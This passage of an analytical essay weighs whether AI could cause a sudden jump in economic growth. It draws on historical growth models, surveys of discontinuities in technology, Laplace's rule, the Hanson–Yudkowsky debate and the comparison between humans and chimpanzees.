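Output can't become infinite, and earlier predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population data and predicted, probably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, mainly because people have fewer children as they get richer. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the critical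 date at 2052, give or take ten years. Roodman's date is close to this, but both draw on much the same historical estimates, so neither independently confirms the other.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. Growth might accelerate enormously, perhaps because of AI, or it might destroy something it depends on. When Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up natural resources, output shot up and then crashed to zero.

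The single curve also fits prehistory poorly. When Roodman fitted the model to data starting a million years ago instead of in 10,000 BC, it gave a 97.8 percent chance that growth would never take off. In this version, productive capacity shrinks by about 0.004 percent a year. Gains balance that loss when output is about $77 million a year, enough for roughly 190,000 people at subsistence. Deevey's guess for the population a million years ago was 125,000, which is below that level.

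Even the standard gradualist model contains a threshold once it allows for losses, as the model of combining tools does. Because of this threshold, a twofold error in a guess about *Homo erectus* could reverse the model's forecast for humanity. In a related simulation with several inputs, Roodman started two economies from levels that differed by only 0.3 percent in everything except population. One stagnated, while the other grew very little for a long time and then exploded around 1800.

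### Separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson interprets much the same history as a few periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits three such periods, or growth modes, to world output since two million BC. Each start date below is when that mode became the largest part of the economy.

| Mode | Start date | Doubling time | Speed-up from the previous mode |
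|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140-fold |

The "mode" before foraging is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Brain growth is an odd comparison for an economy, and Hanson includes it only as a reference point.

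Hanson suggests that a faster growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode would then start as a small sector inside the old economy and grow at its own rate until it dominates. Scientific journals may be an example of such a sector. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century.

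If a fourth economic mode were faster than industry by the same factor as one of the earlier speed-ups, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this might start are much less precise. Counting how many times output doubled during each earlier mode gives 1976 or 1996, both of which have passed. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

The 140-fold speed-up for industry depends on how Hanson combines the growth modes. In a simpler version that adds them together, an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time appears in 1730, followed by one with a 15-year doubling time in 1903. The last two speed-ups are then only about 15-fold and fourfold, and the next doubling time could be from about two and a half weeks to four years.

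Hanson preferred the three-mode version, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, rising eventually to more than 11 percent. Actual growth has since been slower. Output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year.

The foraging mode rests on two population figures from before 10,000 BC. One is 10,000 people two million years ago, which is geneticists' estimate of the breeding population that modern people descend from, not of everyone alive at the time. The other is half a million people around 750,000 BC, but Roodman found that the inputs behind it multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman asked the author, Kenneth Weiss, about this, Weiss assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

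Hanson's series has too few figures to show whether growth accelerated 600,000 years ago, when Paige and Perreault think hominins came to rely on cumulative culture. The steady foraging mode is mostly an assumption, but Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* offers one test of it. If the change from foraging to farming was about as smooth as the change from farming to industry, growth should have sped up gradually from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution 50,000 years ago. McBrearty and Brooks's case against a sudden revolution fits that prediction, though it would fit a single accelerating curve just as well.

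### What the early data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel finds very little evidence that growth has followed a single accelerating curve. He reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel sees almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older acceleration. He thinks a one-time change fits the evidence at least as well.

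A small error could create the appearance of acceleration. In Kremer's series, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average growth rate is clearly higher in the second period. But if the population in AD 1 was 230 million, the average rate would have been the same in both periods. That figure is 36 percent higher than Kremer's, which is within the stated error of 75 percent.

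Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when what matters is whether it is above 0. A curve with B at 0.5 also accelerates and reaches infinity, just less abruptly. He is right, so disproving Kremer's exact claim would not disprove accelerating growth. But when Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data from before the Industrial Revolution don't show that B was above 0 either.

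Paul Christiano, who proposed the doubling test for takeoff speed, accepted in comments on Garfinkel's work that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to be much use, but still thought continuous acceleration more likely. He argued that three separate modes need more adjustable numbers than one curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. He also pointed out that the growth rate kept rising for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, instead of jumping from one steady rate to another.

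Christiano's point about the extra parameters is a good one. Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, but Hanson had eight parameters to adjust. The point about growth after 1500 is weaker, because an industrial revolution that spread slowly from country to country would also make world growth rise gradually.

Newer estimates of past populations come mostly from the number of radiocarbon dates archaeologists have for each period. Garfinkel found several such datasets at least weakly inconsistent with the single curve. They often show bursts of rapid growth in particular regions between 10,000 BC and AD 1. Christiano objected that random shocks to a smoothly accelerating population would produce similar bursts, and that radiocarbon dates may be misleading when people change how they live.

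Fajardo and colleagues recently analyzed radiocarbon dates from ancient Colombia. If the dates track population, then around 3,600 years ago the doubling time fell from about 8,700 years to about 660. The later figure is fairly close to the 909 years Hanson gives for farming. But people in Colombia had been managing plants for some 8,000 years by then, so if this was the start of a farming mode, it came very late.

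### Forecasts from before the Industrial Revolution

Models fitted to the whole of history include the Industrial Revolution in their data, so a harder test is to fit them to earlier data and compare their forecasts with what happened. Open Philanthropy describes how Roodman did this with the single curve. Fitted to output up to 1700, the model produced thousands of possible paths to 1820, and actual output was higher than in about 95 percent of them. Roodman then repeated the test for later dates, each time adding the data up to that point. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to them.

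Roodman tested 14 dates, so one outcome at the 95th percentile of the model's forecasts would not be remarkable. But if the model were right, the chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile would be only about 1 percent. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Recent growth, by contrast, has been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

In a simplified calculation over a longer period, a smooth accelerating curve with B at 0.55, drawn through Roodman's figures for 10,000 BC and 1700, puts output in 2019 at about $1.6 trillion. Steady exponential growth through the same two points gives less than $0.5 trillion. Actual output was $73.6 trillion, so even someone who used the accelerating curve in 1700 would have been too low by a factor of about 45.

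The date at which the curve reaches infinity also depends heavily on the data used. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth from about AD 0 to 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century. Those dates are surprisingly close to the present for forecasts from such old data, but the early figures are so uncertain that this may be luck.

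Hanson's test used data up to 1900, well after industry had taken off. The version that adds modes together predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. This impressive result shows that the model can project a growth mode that has already begun, but it doesn't show that the model can predict the arrival of a new one.

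Hanson's figures allow a rough forecast from before the Industrial Revolution, though he did not report one. Output doubled about nine times during the foraging mode. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed that farming would also last nine doublings, at 909 years each, would have expected the next mode around AD 3300. If growth had then sped up 250-fold again, output would have doubled about every four years. That doubling time is of the right order of magnitude, since Hanson's two estimates for industry are 6.3 and 15 years. But the predicted date is about 1,500 years late, and the forecast relies on doubling times that Hanson estimated with later data. Hanson also found timing harder to estimate than growth rates.

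### How much warning there would be

If growth follows one curve, a further acceleration should be visible in economic statistics decades in advance. Without random shocks, the time left before the curve reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. With B at 0.55, that is about 61 years when growth is 3 percent a year, 30 years at 6 percent and 6 years at 30 percent. Growth would therefore take about 24 years to rise from 6 percent to 30 percent, a common definition of explosive growth.

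A new growth mode would come with much less warning. Hanson gives an example in which the economy shifts to doubling every 2.3 weeks, with the first noticeable effect in 2041. That year, the growth rate rises by 6 percent of its previous value, for example from 4 percent to 4.24 percent, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

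*Testing My Growth Model* contains a similar forecast, that the change will take about five years. This roughly follows from assuming that it will last the same fraction of a doubling time as past transitions did. The change from foraging to farming took about 95,000 years, or about 0.4 of a foraging doubling time. The change from farming to industry, from 1600 to 1900, took about a third of a farming doubling time. The same fractions of a 15-year doubling time are five to six years. Two earlier transitions, one of them very poorly dated, are a weak basis for this estimate, but they suggest that warning times shrink as growth gets faster.

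If new growth modes begin as small, fast-growing sectors, watching those sectors could give much earlier warning than watching total output. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth. Growing to that size from a thousandth of the economy would take roughly 7 to 13 years, and for most of that time it would hardly affect the total. But many small sectors grow quickly for a while and then slow down, so this approach would also produce many false alarms.

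World growth has fallen behind the accelerating curve since about 1960. If growth does follow such a curve, the shortfall is evidence that the feedback behind it has weakened. AI Impacts suggests that this feedback may have depended on population, in which case machines that can replace human workers might restore it. If growth instead comes in modes, a long steady period is normal before the next one starts, so it is weak evidence against another acceleration.

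Someone who trusts neither account can still take what Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* calls an ignorance perspective. Growth has sped up greatly over human history for reasons that nobody fully understands, so it makes sense to give some probability to another acceleration, though this argument doesn't indicate when one would happen.

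## Base rates, reference classes and underlying causes

To estimate the chance of another acceleration, a forecaster can start by counting how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges and explosives to book production.

AI Impacts selected these trends by looking for possible jumps, not at random. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about 90 suggestions, some through a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly. It kept the cases for which it could find data.

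To measure the size of a jump, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or steady exponential growth. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years.

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of at least 100 years. Many came from data so sparse or noisy that a point far from the trend was not very surprising, so they judged which jumps clearly departed from an established trend. Only ten events produced a clear jump of at least 100 years, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends.

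### What the large jumps were like

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest discontinuities in technological progress. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But they were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power.

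AI Impacts suggests why value for money might rise more smoothly than performance. If a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, gunmakers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump, but the benefit per dollar might still rise smoothly. The argument applies only if people can foresee the benefit and spend more to get it, which nobody in the Stone Age could do.

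Other jumps happened because steady progress on one measure reached the level needed to affect another. Planes became faster year by year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner. In a record of crossing times, this appears as slow improvement followed by a jump equal to several centuries of progress at the previous rate. A forecaster who also tracked the range of planes could have anticipated it.

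Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve used for the past trend. AI Impacts counted 11 jumps of ten years or more in the tonnage of the British navy's ships of the line, assuming linear or exponential growth. It found none assuming hyperbolic growth. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic curve also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but apparently no one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

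AI Impacts treats its counts as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because the researchers were looking for jumps. Even so, Grace found large jumps more common than expected. In the average trend, clear jumps of a century or more of progress came about once in a thousand years, which implies roughly a 10 percent chance per century. They made up 1.4 percent of new data points but accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

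Jumps also tended to come with accelerations. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry current without resistance, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until 1987, when a new material put the record 140 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that forecasters should not expect the old growth rate to resume after a jump.

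### Does the Stone Age belong in the survey?

Cumulative culture looks like one of the cases that AI Impacts sets aside because they start from zero. The group defends this exclusion by arguing that an important first appearance should also show up in some broader measure that was already improving. The first planes, for example, were 40 feet wide, but nobody cared about the width of flying machines. By contrast, if a new kind of AI revolutionised the economy, people would notice a sudden change in a long-standing measure, such as how much profit they could make from given resources.

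Cumulative culture did eventually show up in a broader measure, the number of steps in toolmaking, but perhaps very late. If it began 1.8 million years ago, more than a million years passed before the longest stone toolmaking sequence in Paige's sample grew again. A first appearance can therefore be important without soon causing a measurable jump.

The survey's method does not work well on the stone record anyway. In Paige's data, the longest sequence grew from two steps 3.3 million years ago to seven steps 1.8 million years ago, then stayed there. Between 3.3 million and 700,000 years ago, the average rate was one added step every 520,000 years. At that rate, one further step would count as 520,000 years of progress, minus the time since the last data point. If the trend starts 1.8 million years ago instead, the earlier rate is zero and any further step is an infinite jump. AI Impacts'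 cut-offs of 10 and 100 years are meaningless for a record whose dates may be wrong by thousands of years.

Adding the Stone Age as another trend with a large jump would only raise the base rate from 12 in 38 to 13 in 39. Including every metric that starts from zero would raise it to 38 in 38, because each of these technologies must have appeared at some point, and a base rate of 100 percent is useless for forecasting. Leaving those metrics out makes sense when forecasting an established technology, but it also removes cases in which a new process of improvement first appeared, and AI might be one of those.

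### Laplace's rule and the choice of clock

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for something that has never happened. It begins by treating every possible chance per period, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. If the event has not happened in n periods, then

chance of the event in the next period = 1/(n + 2)

chance of no event in the next m periods = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The calculations below are illustrations. After 1,000 millennia of stasis, the chance of a break in the next millennium is 1/1,002. The chance rises to about 9 percent over the next 100 millennia and about one half over the next 1,000. The earlier formula for the survival of handaxes, T/(T + x), gives almost the same answer. Counting in centuries instead of millennia makes almost no difference.

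The estimated chance of a break can change a lot if we count something other than time. For example, if new ideas cause breaks, a million years with few people should count for less than a million years with many. The table compares four clocks for an observer 700,000 years ago who has seen no break in the previous million years. The last column gives the chance of a break by 10,000 years ago.

| Clock | Amount without a break | Amount by 10,000 years ago | Chance of a break |
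|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 million | 690,000 | 41% |
| Doublings of output | 4.5 | 3.1 | 36% |
| Years of human life | 150 billion | 870 billion | 85% |
| New kinds of tool | 58 | 407 | 87% |

The doublings use Hanson's foraging rate, and the years of life use the population figures in Roodman's series, with 125,000 people before one million BC. The figures for kinds of tool come from the example based on the model by Steel and colleagues and are not real counts.

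Doublings give nearly the same answer as years because Hanson assumes steady growth throughout the period. The two differ slightly only because a doubling is such a coarse unit. The other two clocks speed up, so they make a break much more likely. But the observer would also have had to forecast how fast those clocks would run. If they had expected the population to stay at about 300,000 people, its level 700,000 years ago, the years-of-life clock would have given a 59 percent chance of a break instead of 85 percent.

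If the observer counted each step added to the longest toolmaking sequence as a trial, there would be no trials in the previous million years. Laplace's rule would then give even odds that the next step will be the break, but it wouldn't indicate when that step will come.

The choice of clock matters far more today because output now doubles in about 20 years. Suppose we count farming and industry as two breaks in the past million years. With two breaks in n periods, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/(n + 2) for a break in the next period. There have been about 50,000 periods of 20 years, so the chance of another break in the next 20 years is 0.006 percent. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 20 times over the same million years, so using doublings as the clock gives about 13 percent for the next doubling, which is about 2,000 times higher. Counting years of human life gives about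 16 percent for the next 20 years.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Christiano suggested something close to the doublings clock. On this view, accelerations arrive more or less at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output has a significant chance of bringing one. He accepted that recent decades of slower growth might justify assigning a higher chance to stagnation.

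Two past breaks are very little evidence for any of this. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Brian Holtz objects to a similar forecast, arguing that calling two transitions "phase shifts" does not show that they belong to a series that a third would continue. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that we can't assume present growth will continue forever either, so we need some model. Erdil is right, but Holtz's objection is a good reason not to take the 13 percent too seriously.

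### Trends and the things that produce them

Laplace's rule does not determine whether a forecaster should measure time in years or in doublings of the economy. Anyone who counts doublings assumes that whatever causes accelerations speeds up with the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how far to go in reasoning about such causes.

Hanson defends the outside view, which relies on the statistics of similar past cases. Experiments on everyday plans support it. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes one about Christmas shopping. People who planned their shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A commenter there adds that, according to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, simple statistical models generally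 beat experts at forecasting political events.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepts the shopping results but points out that one Christmas is much like another. He contrasts the outside view with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a trend can hold for decades and then fail once someone changes what was producing it. Economists had found, for example, that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the US central bank tried to exploit this by tolerating more inflation, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted.

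Yudkowsky applies this to computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and then researchers who themselves run on chips take over. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total. If the researchers speed up continuously instead of at the end of each doubling, the total falls to about 26 months, and the growth rate is proportional to the speed already reached, as in Roodman's hyperbolic curve with B equal to 1.

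Yudkowsky thinks progress should speed up when researchers think faster, but he does not believe these numbers. A mind a million times as fast as a human's could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be very strange if a world full of such minds still took 18 months to double the speed of a chip.

It is much harder to say how much progress would speed up. Suppose that building factories and running experiments takes up half of the original 18 months, and that faster thinking does not shorten this half. The doublings then take 18 months, 13.5, 11.25 and so on, but never less than nine. Progress becomes at most twice as fast, and the explosion disappears. Past data can't distinguish these two models, because human engineers have always thought at about the same speed.

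A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) objected that engineers already used computers to design chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened, perhaps because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. The commenter thought people who followed the graph had done better than those who tried to outguess it.

Hanson has a similar complaint about causal stories in general, and Yudkowsky quotes him as writing, "It is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms." Hanson wants people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to a distant future, because errors build up in a long chain of untested steps.

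*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) describes one such case. In 1962, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The causal argument for his proposal was unusually strong, and he was right about what computers would do. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

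Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people. He adds in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that even fire, writing and computers did not change the basic growth rate. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart failed because his team's improvements did not do enough to help the team make more of them. That may be true, but it would have been harder to say before the failure.

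### Everyone picks a different reference class

Forecasters who take the outside view agree to rely on similar past cases, then choose different ones and reach completely different answers about advanced AI. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis".

| Who chooses | Reference class | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The futurist Ray Kurzweil | Past growth in computing power | Computing power keeps growing at the usual pace |
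| Hanson | Changes of growth mode, such as farming and industry | The economy soon doubles every week to every month |
| An online commenter | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing happens |
| Yudkowsky, if forced to choose | The origin of life and the start of human design | A change far larger than farming |

Yudkowsky does not see how to settle such a dispute, because people who disagree about reference classes tend to repeat that theirs is the obvious one, whereas people who disagree about causes can at least look for evidence about them. He also thinks forecasts based on reference classes are often more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, such as the forecast that the next growth mode will have a doubling time between a month and a year.

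Hanson replied to the 2010 post that the inside and outside views differ in degree. He argued that every forecast relies on abstractions, and what matters is how well people have tested them. Growth rates have proved useful in many settings, whereas Yudkowsky's concepts mostly have not. This is a fair argument for using growth rates as a measure, but it doesn't show that farming is a good comparison for AI.

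Robin Hanson's forecasts show how much the choice of reference class matters. In 2008, Hanson used past growth modes to conclude that another transition would be substantially overdue within a century. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several, partly because most innovation consists of many small improvements. Both forecasts could be right, because something other than human-level AI could cause the next transition, but they would lead to very different plans. Recent AI progress makes his timeline for human-level AI look far too long.

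### When to trust each method

Yudkowsky wondered in 2008 how often causal reasoning had beaten trend extrapolation when the two gave different predictions, and could not think of a historical test. The first nuclear pile is a reasonable test. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. A forecaster with only those readings would have expected the same after the next pull. Fermi, who had calculated what the neutrons would do, said before that pull that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

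Causal reasoning failed in the case of superconductors. Physicists took a Nobel Prize-winning theory of superconductivity to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). The material that broke the trend in 1987 worked at over 90 kelvin. The theory was no better a guide than the trend, and it would have made a forecaster more confident in the wrong answer.

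Fermi understood the causes well enough to calculate the critical point and could measure how close the pile was to it. Without that kind of knowledge, a forecaster may still be able to infer the direction of a change from its causes, but not reliably its size or date. The outside view works best when there are many similar cases and the new one resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other. Even Yudkowsky would not have bet in 2008 against the trend in chips continuing to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing them.

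Neither method would have predicted the known accelerations well. If cumulative culture began 600,000 years ago, Laplace's rule would have given the observer 700,000 years ago only a 9 percent chance of a break within the next 100,000 years. A causal forecast would have required knowing the number of learners or how accurately they copied, and archaeologists still cannot measure either.

Before farming, output had doubled about nine times at Hanson's foraging rate without a break in that trend, so the chance of a break during the next doubling was about 1 in 11. But that doubling would have taken more than 200,000 years, so the chance of a break in the next thousand years was only about 0.04 percent. Someone who saw people tending wild plants might have guessed that farming would one day support far more people, but they could still have been wrong about the date by thousands of years, as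 the long delay in ancient Colombia suggests.

A forecaster in 1700 could have counted one earlier break, the start of farming, in about 13 doublings of output. Laplace's rule then gives a 13 percent chance of another break in the next doubling, so the Industrial Revolution would still have looked unlikely. The best causal theory of the period did worse. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep cancelling out any gains in food production, which was a good account of most earlier history but stopped being true of Britain within a few decades.

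## Whether human origins are evidence for a sudden jump in AI

Farming and industry changed what people could do without changing their brains much. Human evolution changed brains as well, so people who expect a sudden jump in AI often treat it as a closer precedent. Their argument has five steps:

1. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in the history of animals.
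2. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' but have much the same anatomy.
3. Humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones.
4. Fairly small changes to a mind near the human level can therefore greatly increase what it can achieve.
5. AI developers may at some point make changes like these to systems near that level, and AI would then leap ahead as humans did.

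Evolution has been producing brainier animals for about 500 million years, and AI research began in the mid-1950s. Astral Codex Ten scales the first period to the length of the second, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. The comparison is forced, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, because nothing connects the two timescales.

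Astral Codex Ten also notes that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans, but the first increase had much less impressive results. Either something special happens near the human level, or something other than brain size made the difference.

The archaeological record fits poorly with the fourth step of the argument. By Paige's count, the longest sequence for making a stone tool 700,000 years ago had about seven steps, one more than a chimpanzee needs to make a termite brush. Hominins already had much larger brains than chimpanzees, but an observer who compared the two species' tools would have had little reason to predict a Moon landing. Most of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements opened within the last 12,000 years, long after human brains had reached their present size.

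Culture, writing and larger populations must therefore deserve some of the credit, which leaves less for individual intelligence. Yudkowsky discusses this objection and a reply to it, which is that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra after a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. If human achievements required both better brains and shared knowledge, there may be no correct way to divide the credit.

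### What the growth of brains implies

In 2013, Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of the argument that doesn't depend on the Moon landing. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how their brains work rather than from brain size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough for human intelligence, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

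The growth of the brain is still informative because a human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a slightly smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. But hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how brains worked made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

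He also argues that the fossil record shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns. *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after the ape-like hominins called australopithecines, and modern humans about 1.8 million years after that. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the previous one, the second interval would have been 32 million years.

One objection is that these species are arbitrary markers, like the names archaeologists give to stone tool traditions. Yudkowsky answers that a graph of brain size over time looks straight or curves slightly upwards. He adds that if returns diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Among the millions of poisonous species, for instance, none is far ahead of all the others.

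Brains may have kept improving at the same pace only because selection for intelligence became much stronger. Yudkowsky thinks it probably did, but he uses two standard results from genetics to limit how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With s at 3 percent and N at 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. With s at only 0.03 percent, the chance is 0.06 percent and the spread takes more than two million years. Brains could hardly have evolved as fast as they did if each improvement had brought so little benefit.

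This is a good argument about reproductive success, but reproductive success is different from technological ability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a small mental advantage might bring a large reproductive one, for example if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. An AI that is slightly better than its rivals at working out a protein's structure doesn't get a similarly outsized advantage at that task.

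Another difficulty is that brains stopped growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and Yudkowsky concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolutionary history. Difficult childbirth may explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but it doesn't fully explain why growth stopped, since many people have above-average heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Either extra brain tissue no longer improved thinking much, or it did but people who thought better didn't have many more children.

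By Yudkowsky's reasoning, then, the reproductive returns on larger brains had levelled off by the time technology took off. This suggests that reproductive success is a poor guide to the technological returns on intelligence, which are the returns that matter for AI and may not have levelled off.

AI Impacts considers a version of the argument based on brain size alone, in which modestly increasing an AI's computing hardware would greatly improve its ability. Its main objection is that if extra hardware is such a cheap way to improve AI, developers should already be using a lot of it. Differences among living people don't suggest very large gains from a bigger brain either. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3, so brain size accounts for at most 9 percent of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. The mathematician John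 von Neumann, his example of extreme intelligence, did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size.

### Evolution was not selecting for technology

Christiano replied in 2018 that natural selection hardly ever favoured chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building on one another's knowledge. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but a chimpanzee with such a change would not have had many more offspring. Natural selection does not favour a trait because it will help distant descendants, and an individual gains little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. Once conditions changed so that these abilities did help individuals reproduce, they could improve very quickly.

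AI developers want useful systems throughout development, so Christiano expects them to adopt such changes as they become available. The wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument* credits AI researcher Richard Ngo with naming the argument. Astral Codex Ten compares chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but few companies would make that mistake for long.

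A hypothetical example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose 50 simple changes would each improve some ability by 10 percent. If nothing selects for that ability at first, and all 50 changes later arrive almost together, the ability jumps about 117-fold. A developer who adopts one change a month reaches the same level after about four years, and has a slightly better product to sell every month.

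In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects weaker but useful AI to "have radically transformed the world" before very powerful AI exists. AI Impacts draws a similar conclusion from the same reply. Someone selecting for human-like success all along could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

AI Impacts finds the human-chimpanzee argument weak for now, but lists evidence that could make it compelling. This includes evidence on whether individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, whether natural selection had been favouring those tasks, and how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than sharing innovations.

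### Why other animals have so little culture

Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) examines whether natural selection missed something simple. He divides the relevant abilities into general mental skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the first two but very limited at cultural skills. Parrots can form words but have nothing like a simple language. Ngo gives three possible explanations and roughly estimates how likely each is to be the main one.

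| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful until other abilities are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly, even if developers select for it throughout |
| Natural selection did not directly favour the skills | 45% | Progress may be smooth if developers select for usefulness |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human abilities | 15% | Important skills may appear quickly once others are in place |

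Ngo bases the 40 percent explanation on Lewis and Laland's finding that small gains in copying accuracy make skills last much longer. He also suggests that culture may be more useful in larger groups. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so better copying might make skills learnable one after another and the total number would rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point.

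Christiano's 45 percent explanation is that language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and that listeners have to worry about lies. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are enough, because chimpanzees help each other in ways that involve similar problems of trust. But he can imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

Research on social learning gives some support to both explanations. The puzzle-box experiment by Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggests that chimpanzees already have some of the necessary ability, which fits Christiano's account. But in the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, culture was hard to start among mostly solitary learners, even though natural selection favoured copying whenever it was advantageous.

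### Could developers miss something too?

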